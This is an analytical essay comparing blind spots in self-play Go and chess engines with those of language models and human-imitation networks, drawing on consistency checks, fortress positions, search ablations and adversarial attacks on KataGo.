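A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo either has one or two bugs that more training could remove, or has so many misjudgements that someone can always find another. Later results fall between the two. KataGo has one main weakness, since nearly all the reliable attacks use a ring, but it has to learn to handle each version almost separately, whereas people find the versions about equally easy. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger collection of attacks might eventually produce a full defence.

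In August 2026, Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people can now beat the best engines by "playing dumb" with messy moves, even after giving them nine stones. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites no games or engine versions, so it doesn't show whether the latest KataGo still has the weakness.

### Consistency checks on Leela

Nobody has published an equally reliable trick against a top chess engine, but consistency checks can find individual misjudgements. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran four on Leela Chess Zero. In two of them, they turned or mirrored boards without pawns or castling rights, and swapped the colours, much as Hu and colleagues later did with language models. The other two compare Leela's evaluations before and after a move:

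- *Recommended move:* the evaluation should stay about the same after Leela plays the move it considers best.
- *Forced move:* if a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.

The check with turned boards used 200,000 artificial positions with eight pieces each. The other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Leela searched 400 nodes (positions) for each evaluation. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score.

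| Check | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

Large errors are rare, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is about 120. In one, from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could checkmate. Large disagreements on the colour swap were far more common among the language models that Hu and colleagues tested.

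Leela's excellent result on the colour swap probably reflects its design more than its understanding. AlphaZero-style networks receive the board from the point of view of the player to move, so a position and its colour-swapped version are almost identical as inputs. At matched strength, Stockfish's evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 25.0% of colour swaps and 25.6% of recommended moves. Its evaluation scale isn't directly comparable with Leela's, but the colour swap was clearly not an easy check for Stockfish.

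These errors can't be due to self-play alone. Fluri and colleagues also tested a version of Stockfish with an evaluation function written by people, and it sometimes failed each of the four checks too.

More search makes Leela more consistent. The table shows the results for recommended moves.

| Nodes searched | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
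| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

Searching the first few hundred nodes removes most of the large errors. From 400 to 3,200 nodes, failures fall by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so each doubling removes about 30% to 47% of them on average.

Random sampling also understates how many errors someone could find by looking for them. Fluri and colleagues searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the positions with the largest disagreements, then combines and alters them. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, the share of positions whose evaluations differed by more than 0.5 when the board was rotated rose from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

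### Fortresses and Penrose positions

A fortress is a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely because the stronger side has no way in. This example, with White to move, is by the physicist Roger Penrose:

```
8  k n b . . . . .
7  . b . p . . . .
6  p . p P b . . .
5  P . P . . . . .
4  . . . . . . p .
3  . . . . . . P p
2  . . . . . . . P
1  K . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black has three bishops and a knight against only pawns, yet the game is a draw. All three bishops move on light squares and all of White's pawns stand on dark ones, so the bishops can never capture them. No pawn can move, and Black's king and knight can't get out of their corner. White only has to move the king back and forth between a1 and b2.

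An engine's own games would hardly ever produce three bishops on squares of the same colour. Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions, including two by Penrose, variations on them and other fortresses. They trained several versions of AlphaZero at a reduced scale and had each one judge whether each position was a win, a draw or a loss, using a million search simulations per position.

| Where training games began | Tested on | Correct |
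|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | All 53 positions | 3.64% |
| Half from test positions and other puzzles | The same positions | 96.23% |
| As above, with 36 of the 53 positions | The other 17, chosen at random | 88.24% |
| As above, but without one Penrose position and its variations | That position and its variations | 11.76% |

Zahavy and colleagues had AlphaZero play from these positions without giving it the solutions. The network could therefore learn to judge them, and it had failed mainly because its earlier training games never reached them. This is the most direct evidence that self-play leaves gaps. But what AlphaZero learned from one family of positions barely helped with another, much as KataGo learned to handle some rings and not others. The last two rows rest on only 17 positions each, so their percentages are imprecise.

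The 3.64% also understates AlphaZero's ability. With full-scale training, it got 40.9% right using a million simulations and 45.3% using 100 million. Zahavy and colleagues used two scoring tolerances, which may account for some of the difference between 3.64% and 40.9%.

Stockfish 15 scored only 56.6% with 20 minutes per position, so fortresses are hard for other engines too. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela built a fortress from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. Stockfish evaluated its advantage at seven pawns after searching 11 billion nodes, and its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves.

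Zahavy and colleagues also tried to make AlphaZero's training more varied. They trained a team of ten players within one network and rewarded nine of them for placing their pieces differently from the others. At least one of the ten was correct in 54.7% of the positions, compared with 45.3% for ordinary AlphaZero. The team was also about 50 rating points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero when each opening was assigned to the player who was best at it. The added variety helped far less than training on the right positions did.

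### When does more search help?

These engines combine a network with search, which repairs many of the network's mistakes. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) shows this with tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check every position. AlphaZero played perfectly with search, but much worse when it chose moves from its network alone. In Go, raising KataGo's search from 512 to 4,096 visits cut the atari attack's success from 81% to 4%. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Beyond the Board* suggested that this attack and the gift attack work by delaying the disaster until just beyond what the network can foresee. That would explain why deeper search helps against both.

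Search helps less when the network makes the same mistake about every position the search reaches. If a search averages 400 evaluations, each wrong by about 0.4 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the average is off by about 0.02. If all 400 are too high by 0.4, so is the average. The ring attacks appear to involve this second kind of error. KataGo rates the ring as safe in one line after another, and its evaluation changes only once the capture is close.

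Search can also fail because the network steers it away from the right move. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela failed to find the solution to Plaskett's puzzle, a composed chess position with a forced checkmate 30 half-moves deep, after searching 60 million nodes. Stockfish 14 found it, but only after a long search, because its own shortcuts also led it to neglect the winning line at first.

Fortresses cause a third problem, because no line of play shows the stronger side failing to win. The game is drawn under the rules only after 100 half-moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a search that covers many alternatives can rarely reach that far ahead. This may be why a hundred times more search raised AlphaZero's score on the Penrose set by only about four percentage points.

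## Does exposure to human games give fewer blind spots, or different ones?

Learning from human games seems to give a system different blind spots, but there is little evidence that it gives fewer. General language models and self-play engines differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question. Better evidence comes from chess-only networks that have some features of each.

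### The two error profiles

Tactics are the easiest to compare because both kinds of system have been tested on puzzles. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) sorts its puzzles by theme. On those about hanging pieces, GPT-5 solved 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 4%. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, AlphaZero solved 95.6% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles and Leela solved 99.6%, each with 400 search simulations per move.

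The table adds five other kinds of test. Answers marked "Inferred" follow from how a system works but have not been measured in an experiment.

| Test | General language models | Self-play engines |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Measured: the leading models make over 99% of their moves legally when they see the board | Untested for the network alone, because code removes illegal moves |
| Board tracking | Measured: two reasoning models from 2025 rebuilt 5% and 1% of positions from long games | Inferred: no errors, because code updates the board |
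| Simple tactics | Measured: 4% to 96% of puzzles about hanging pieces | Measured: 95.6% to 99.6% of mixed puzzles, with search |
| Unusual positions | Measured: GPT-5 lost about 7.5 times as much per move after random openings as in familiar positions | Measured: AlphaZero judged 40.9% of a set of fortresses and similar positions correctly |
| Equivalent positions | Measured: six models were consistent on at most 10.6% of rotated boards | Measured: Leela was badly inconsistent on 0.09% of turned boards |
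| Deliberate attack | Untested | Measured in Go, where KataGo lost most games; no reliable attack is known in chess |

For legality and board tracking, the engine column describes ordinary code rather than anything a network learned. Most of the language-model figures come from 2025 models, and the best current models may do much better.

The gap on equivalent positions is the most striking, and the two studies used similar limits. The language models failed if their evaluations differed by more than 300 centipawns, which is about 25 points of Win% from a level position. Leela failed if its evaluations differed by 25 points of expected score.

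But Leela searched 400 positions before each answer, while most of the language models answered without reasoning. Search makes a large difference on such tests. Martin and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper, and that the inconsistencies in each position disappeared beyond a certain depth. A fairer test would let the language models reason before answering too.

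### The case for fewer blind spots

People blunder, try unsound ideas and play on in hopeless endings, so their games contain many positions that self-play avoids. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Allie on 91 million human blitz games, with roughly equal numbers from each rating band. The variety in such games could matter a great deal, since AlphaZero learned to judge fortresses once its training games started from fortress positions.

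People also seem to resist the circular attack that beats KataGo, since the attacking program loses to amateurs. This evidence is indirect because it comes from games against particular programs, not from a count of how often people lose ring-shaped groups of stones.

It is also unclear whether experience of human games is what protects people, since a person can count the empty points next to a ring even if the ring looks unfamiliar. One could test this by running the attack against a Go network trained only to imitate people. If that network also lost its rings, exposure to human games would not be enough to protect against the attack.

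Another problem is that unusual structures rarely occur in human games. If one arises in one game in a million, Allie's 91 million training games would contain about 91 examples. Even 800 ring positions per million training games didn't protect KataGo from new versions of the attack. Chess networks may need fewer examples than Go networks, but one per million still seems unlikely to give much protection.

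How training positions are sampled also matters. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* compared two ways of drawing them from the same million human games. A small network that saw each distinct position about equally often solved 83.3% of test puzzles. The same kind of network solved only 49.9% when positions appeared as often as they do in real games, which meant that common openings were repeated many times. A language model trained on ordinary game records sees something close to this second distribution. Human games may contain the variety that self-play lacks, but much of it is lost if training concentrates on the first ten moves.

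### The case for different blind spots

Language models propose illegal moves and lose track of where the pieces are. An engine's code prevents both errors, so they are poor evidence about whether human games or self-play make better training data.

The code can even hide a complete lack of the skill. Google DeepMind trained the main network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* on positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish scored every legal move in each position, and the network learned to predict the scores. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted score. People call it the searchless transformer because it does no search.

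The DeepMind team also tested what such a network would choose if it were not restricted to legal moves. On positions from human games, its choice was legal 0.5% of the time. The training data contained no illegal moves, so the network's scores for them are arbitrary, and with 1,968 moves to choose from, an illegal one nearly always scores highest. A network trained to predict Stockfish's best move, and so to give other moves little probability, chose a legal move 99.5% of the time. A system can therefore play very good chess without having learned which moves are legal, as long as something else supplies the legal moves.

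A more genuine difference is that networks trained on human games learn some human errors. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* trained AlphaZero's type of network on human games instead of self-play, using 12 million games for each of nine rating bands. The resulting Maia networks predicted human moves better than Leela did at almost every level of move quality, including blunders. Maia plays the move it considers most likely, so whenever it correctly predicts a blunder, it would also make it. However, all the networks predicted bad moves less well than good ones, so Maia picks up only some human mistakes.

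Imitation also makes a network sensitive to things that don't affect the best move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, the latest network in the Maia series, and reports that such networks predict human moves substantially better when they receive the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Recent moves help to predict a person's next move because they reveal the person's plans and weaknesses. But apart from repetitions and a few special rules, the best move depends only on the current board. A network that has learned to use the history may play the same position well or badly depending on how it arose, as Carlini found with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

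These differences shouldn't be exaggerated. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* also measured how often two systems chose the same move in positions from human games.

| Pair | Same move |
|---|---|
| Maia-1100 and Maia-1900 | 65% |
| Maia-1900 and the strongest Leela | 63% |
| The strongest Leela and the next strongest | 62% |
| The strongest Leela and Stockfish | 47% |
| Maia-1900 and Stockfish | 46% |

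The strongest Leela agreed with Maia-1900 about as often as with a weaker version of itself, and far more often than with Stockfish. So networks of similar design made fairly similar choices in ordinary positions, whether they had learned from human games or from self-play. But two systems can agree on all the easy moves and still make different mistakes, so a better comparison would count only the positions where at least one of them blunders.

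### The case that they can't be compared

Differences between GPT's and AlphaZero's blind spots might come from search, from the rules supplied to AlphaZero or from strength alone, since a player rated 2000 makes many errors that a superhuman engine avoids. Both answers to this section's question assume instead that the differences are related to human games.

This objection is right about GPT and AlphaZero, but other systems differ from them in fewer ways:

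| System | Learned from | Board and rules | Search during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | Broad text, including human games | Depends on the test set-up | None, apart from written reasoning |
| Allie | Human games | Receives earlier moves, not the board | None, or about 50 simulations |
| Maia and Maia-3 | Human games | Receive the board; code removes illegal moves | None |
| Searchless transformer | Positions from human games, scored by Stockfish | Receives the board; code removes illegal moves | None |
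| AlphaZero and Leela | Self-play | Receive the board; code removes illegal moves | Normally, but can play without it |

Allie helps separate the effect of the rules from that of the data. It started with GPT-2's weights but then trained only on chess, and it receives only a list of moves, much like a completion model that continues a PGN. Zhang and colleagues checked whether its top-ranked move was legal when illegal moves were not filtered out. It was legal essentially 100% of the time in human games, 99.9% in games of random moves, and 96.6% in random games when the player was in check.

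So a network can learn the rules from human games alone, well enough to follow them in games no person would play. The illegal moves of general language models must therefore have other causes, such as too little chess in their training or the difficulty of playing through a conversation. But the 99.9% is an average. When Balogh and Jelasity had a program choose moves to provoke errors, a similar network made illegal moves in most games that began with random openings.

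Search accounts for much of the difference in strength. The gains from search in the table are only roughly comparable, because the AlphaZero and Leela ratings come from a tournament between programs, while Allie's come from games against people rated about 2500.

| System | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 693 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2858 | 566 |
| Allie | 2136 | 2528 | 392 |

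Allie's gain came from an average of only 50 search simulations per move, with more in positions where a person would think for longer. Zhang and colleagues report that without search, Allie blundered pieces in ways that strong players don't. Learning from people alone didn't make its mistakes human, probably because people look ahead before they move and the version without search didn't.

Without search, an engine also performs much more like a language model. AlphaZero's move-choosing network solved 56.1% of the 10,000 Lichess puzzles by itself, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5%. The comparison favours the language model, because the puzzles come from the kind of games it learned from. Search doesn't fully explain engines' tactical skill, since Leela's network solved 88.6% without it. Still, that skill comes largely from looking ahead, so it shouldn't be credited to self-play.

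### Separating the positions from the moves

A network trained on human games learns which positions arise and which moves people play in them. Seeing those positions might remove blind spots, while learning the moves might add new ones.

The 2026 human-imitation networks can't separate these effects, since they all learn both. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) compared three of them on 28,000 blitz positions. Allie 2.0 predicted 57.5% of the human moves, and Maia-3 and Marcus's own Chessbook-1 each predicted 57.3%. These accuracy scores also reveal little about blind spots. As Marcus points out, a network that puts 5% of its probability on strange blunders would make about two of them in a 40-move game, however well it predicted the other moves.

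Monroe and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They used one network design for two purposes, training Maia-3 on human games and a network called Leela-CF on games that Leela had played against itself. With the searchless transformer, this fills three of the four possible combinations:

| | Learns which moves people play | Learns an engine's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Positions from human games | Maia-3 | Searchless transformer |
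| Positions from self-play | None | Leela-CF |

Comparing Maia-3 with the searchless transformer would show the effect of copying human moves. Comparing the searchless transformer with Leela-CF would show the effect of training on human positions. The case for fewer blind spots depends on this second effect.

The results so far measure only strength. When both networks score every legal move and pick the best, Leela-CF is rated 2466 and the searchless transformer 2299. Leela-CF also solves more Lichess puzzles, 97.2% against 94.2%, even though the puzzles come from human games and it never trained on any. This is some evidence that a network can play human positions well without training on them, but the networks differ in design, and the puzzles are not unusual positions. A more informative experiment would test both networks on Penrose positions, promoted pieces and shuffled starting positions.

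### Why did the searchless transformer do better against people?

The searchless transformer's rating depends heavily on its opponents. It reached 2895 in 174 Lichess blitz games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 in 228 games against other programs. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* offers three possible explanations:

- People tend to resign when they are clearly losing. Programs play on, which gives the network more chances to spoil a won game.
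- Most people on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the two groups of players may have ratings that don't match.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, and programs may punish these more severely than people do.

The network does have an odd weakness in won positions. Its training data scored every forced checkmate as 100%, so it can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It also has no memory of its earlier plan, so it may switch between winning plans without completing any. The DeepMind team worked around this by having Stockfish choose the move when the network rated all of its top five moves as completely winning. The weakness came from the way the team labelled the data, not from self-play or human games.

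Strong players who studied the games support the third explanation. They described an aggressive style, with many sacrifices that set difficult problems but weren't always sound. In most of its losses to programs, the network lost because of a single tactical blunder. In one game, it captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop and lost the bishop after White pushed a pawn to g4.

These comments can't show how much of the 596-point gap is due to tactics. No other system in the study has a rating based only on games against people, so there is nothing to compare the gap with. If a searching engine rated 2300 against programs also reached about 2900 against people, mismatched ratings would be enough to explain the gap. If that engine stayed close to 2300, the network's own style and mistakes would be the more likely cause.

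### What Queen adds

Queen is a Princeton system in which Bhaskar and colleagues joined a Leela network to a small language model, giving the language model a chess engine's representation of the board. Its final rating is 2697.

To see what the Leela network contributed, the researchers removed it from an early version of the system and gave the language model a written list of the pieces and their squares instead. In another test, they kept the network but skipped the first stage of training, in which the language model learns to read the network by answering questions about positions.

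| Early version of Queen | Rating | Puzzles where the first move was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Written list of pieces, no Leela network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Leela network, no training in reading it | 514 | 1.3% |

The 514 should be compared with the early version's 1782, not the final 2697. It also appears to be a floor, since another model in the study got exactly 514 after losing all 32 of its games. The ablation does show that the small language model needed both the Leela network and practice in using it.

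The Leela network supplies chess judgement as well as an accurate representation of the board, so this test can't establish that language models play badly because they fail to represent the board accurately. One could separate the two effects by attaching a network that represents the board accurately but has never learned which moves are good.

Results on the training questions hint at where the difficulty lies. After this stage, the system correctly answered 99.97% of questions about where pieces would stand up to eight moves later, but 96.07% of questions about what the pieces could do then, such as which captures were possible. GPT-4.1 showed the same kind of gap.

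In 1,000 positions from human games, the finished Queen's first move was a mistake 2.9% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A mistake is a move that loses at least 10 percentage points of winning chances. These are ordinary positions, so the result doesn't show whether Queen has inherited a self-play network's weaknesses in rare ones. Queen also chose a different move from Leela's in 53.8% of a set of positions, but each of those positions had at least five good moves, so this doesn't show whether Queen inherited those weaknesses either.

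### Measuring the drop from normal strength

A fair measure of blind spots would compare each system's play in a given class of position with its own normal strength, and would adjust for classes that are harder for everyone.

One way to do this is to give the same positions to reference players of known rating, who can be people or engines of limited strength. Let R be the rating of the reference players who lose as much Win% per move as the system does. Then

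```
drop = R(ordinary positions) − R(positions in the class)
```

All the numbers in this example are invented. The class is positions with three or more queens, where the reference players do worse at every level.

| Reference players' rating (invented) | Win% lost per move, ordinary positions | Win% lost per move, three or more queens |
|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 1600 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 2000 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
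| 2400 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Three invented systems then play the same positions:

| System (invented) | Loss, ordinary | Loss, three or more queens | Matching ratings | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2.5 | 9.0 | 2000 and 1200 | 800 |
| Self-play network | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2400 and 2000 | 400 |
| Human-imitation network | 4.0 | 7.0 | 1600 and 1600 | 0 |

The language model falls twice as far in rating as the self-play network, although the two look about equally fragile in raw losses, which rise by factors of 3.6 and 3.3 respectively. The imitation network loses 75% more per move with the extra queens, but it has no blind spot there because players of its strength do just as badly.

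The 515-point difference between a small searchless network's ordinary and Chess960 ratings is a crude real case of such a drop.

The tester should run every system both with and without a list of legal moves, so that an engine gets no credit for rules built into its code. Superhuman engines would need other engines as reference players. Some classes also need positions whose true result is known, because Stockfish misevaluates some fortresses.

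The tester should also choose the classes before seeing any results, because a class picked for its low score may have scored low partly by chance. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, GPT-5 averaged about 86% over 18 puzzle themes and did worst on trapped pieces and defensive moves, with 68% on each. Every score is a multiple of four, which suggests only 25 puzzles per theme. With so few puzzles, chance alone would often put the lowest of 18 scores at around 72% to 76%. The two themes may also be harder in general, rather than particular weaknesses of GPT-5. They would be good classes to test next, with more puzzles and some reference players.

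### Has anyone attacked a language model at chess?

No one seems to have published an opponent trained to beat a general language model at chess. The closest is Balogh and Jelasity's program, which gets small chess-only networks to make illegal moves. It needs the probabilities these networks assign to every move, which outsiders can't get from GPT or Gemini in the same way.

KataGo's superhuman results did not reveal its weakness, which Wang and colleagues found by training an attacker. A language model's 2200 rating is no better evidence that it has no such weakness.

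Cost is one obstacle to training an attacker against a language model. Bhaskar and colleagues report that a game with GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort often costs more than $15. At that price, a thousand games would cost over $15,000. Measuring one version of the KataGo attack took about that many games, and training an attacker would take many more. Cheaper models make the idea more practical. Gemini 4 Carbon at low effort costs 15 cents a game, so $15,000 would buy 100,000 games. An attacker could also practise on an open model and then try the same tricks on a closed one, since the KataGo attack occasionally worked on other Go engines without further training.

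The chessbenchllm developer predicts that people would beat language models more often than the ratings imply, which is plausible but untested. The searchless transformer's results suggest the opposite, since it did far better against people than against programs. However, its human opponents had little reason to study it. The DeepMind team also made its first five moves slightly random to prevent simple exploits through repeated play, and they acknowledge that determined opponents might still find weaknesses.

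KataGo's history supports only half of the prediction, because people could use the ring attack but needed a program to find it. People may find language models' weaknesses more easily, because the models' errors are often visible to any club player.

The prediction would be fairly easy to test. Club players could each play twenty games against the same language model, studying the games as they went, then do the same against a Maia version of equal rating. If their scores rose much faster against the language model, they would have found something to exploit. A rise in score from 50% to 76% would mean the model was playing about 200 points below its rating against people who knew it well.
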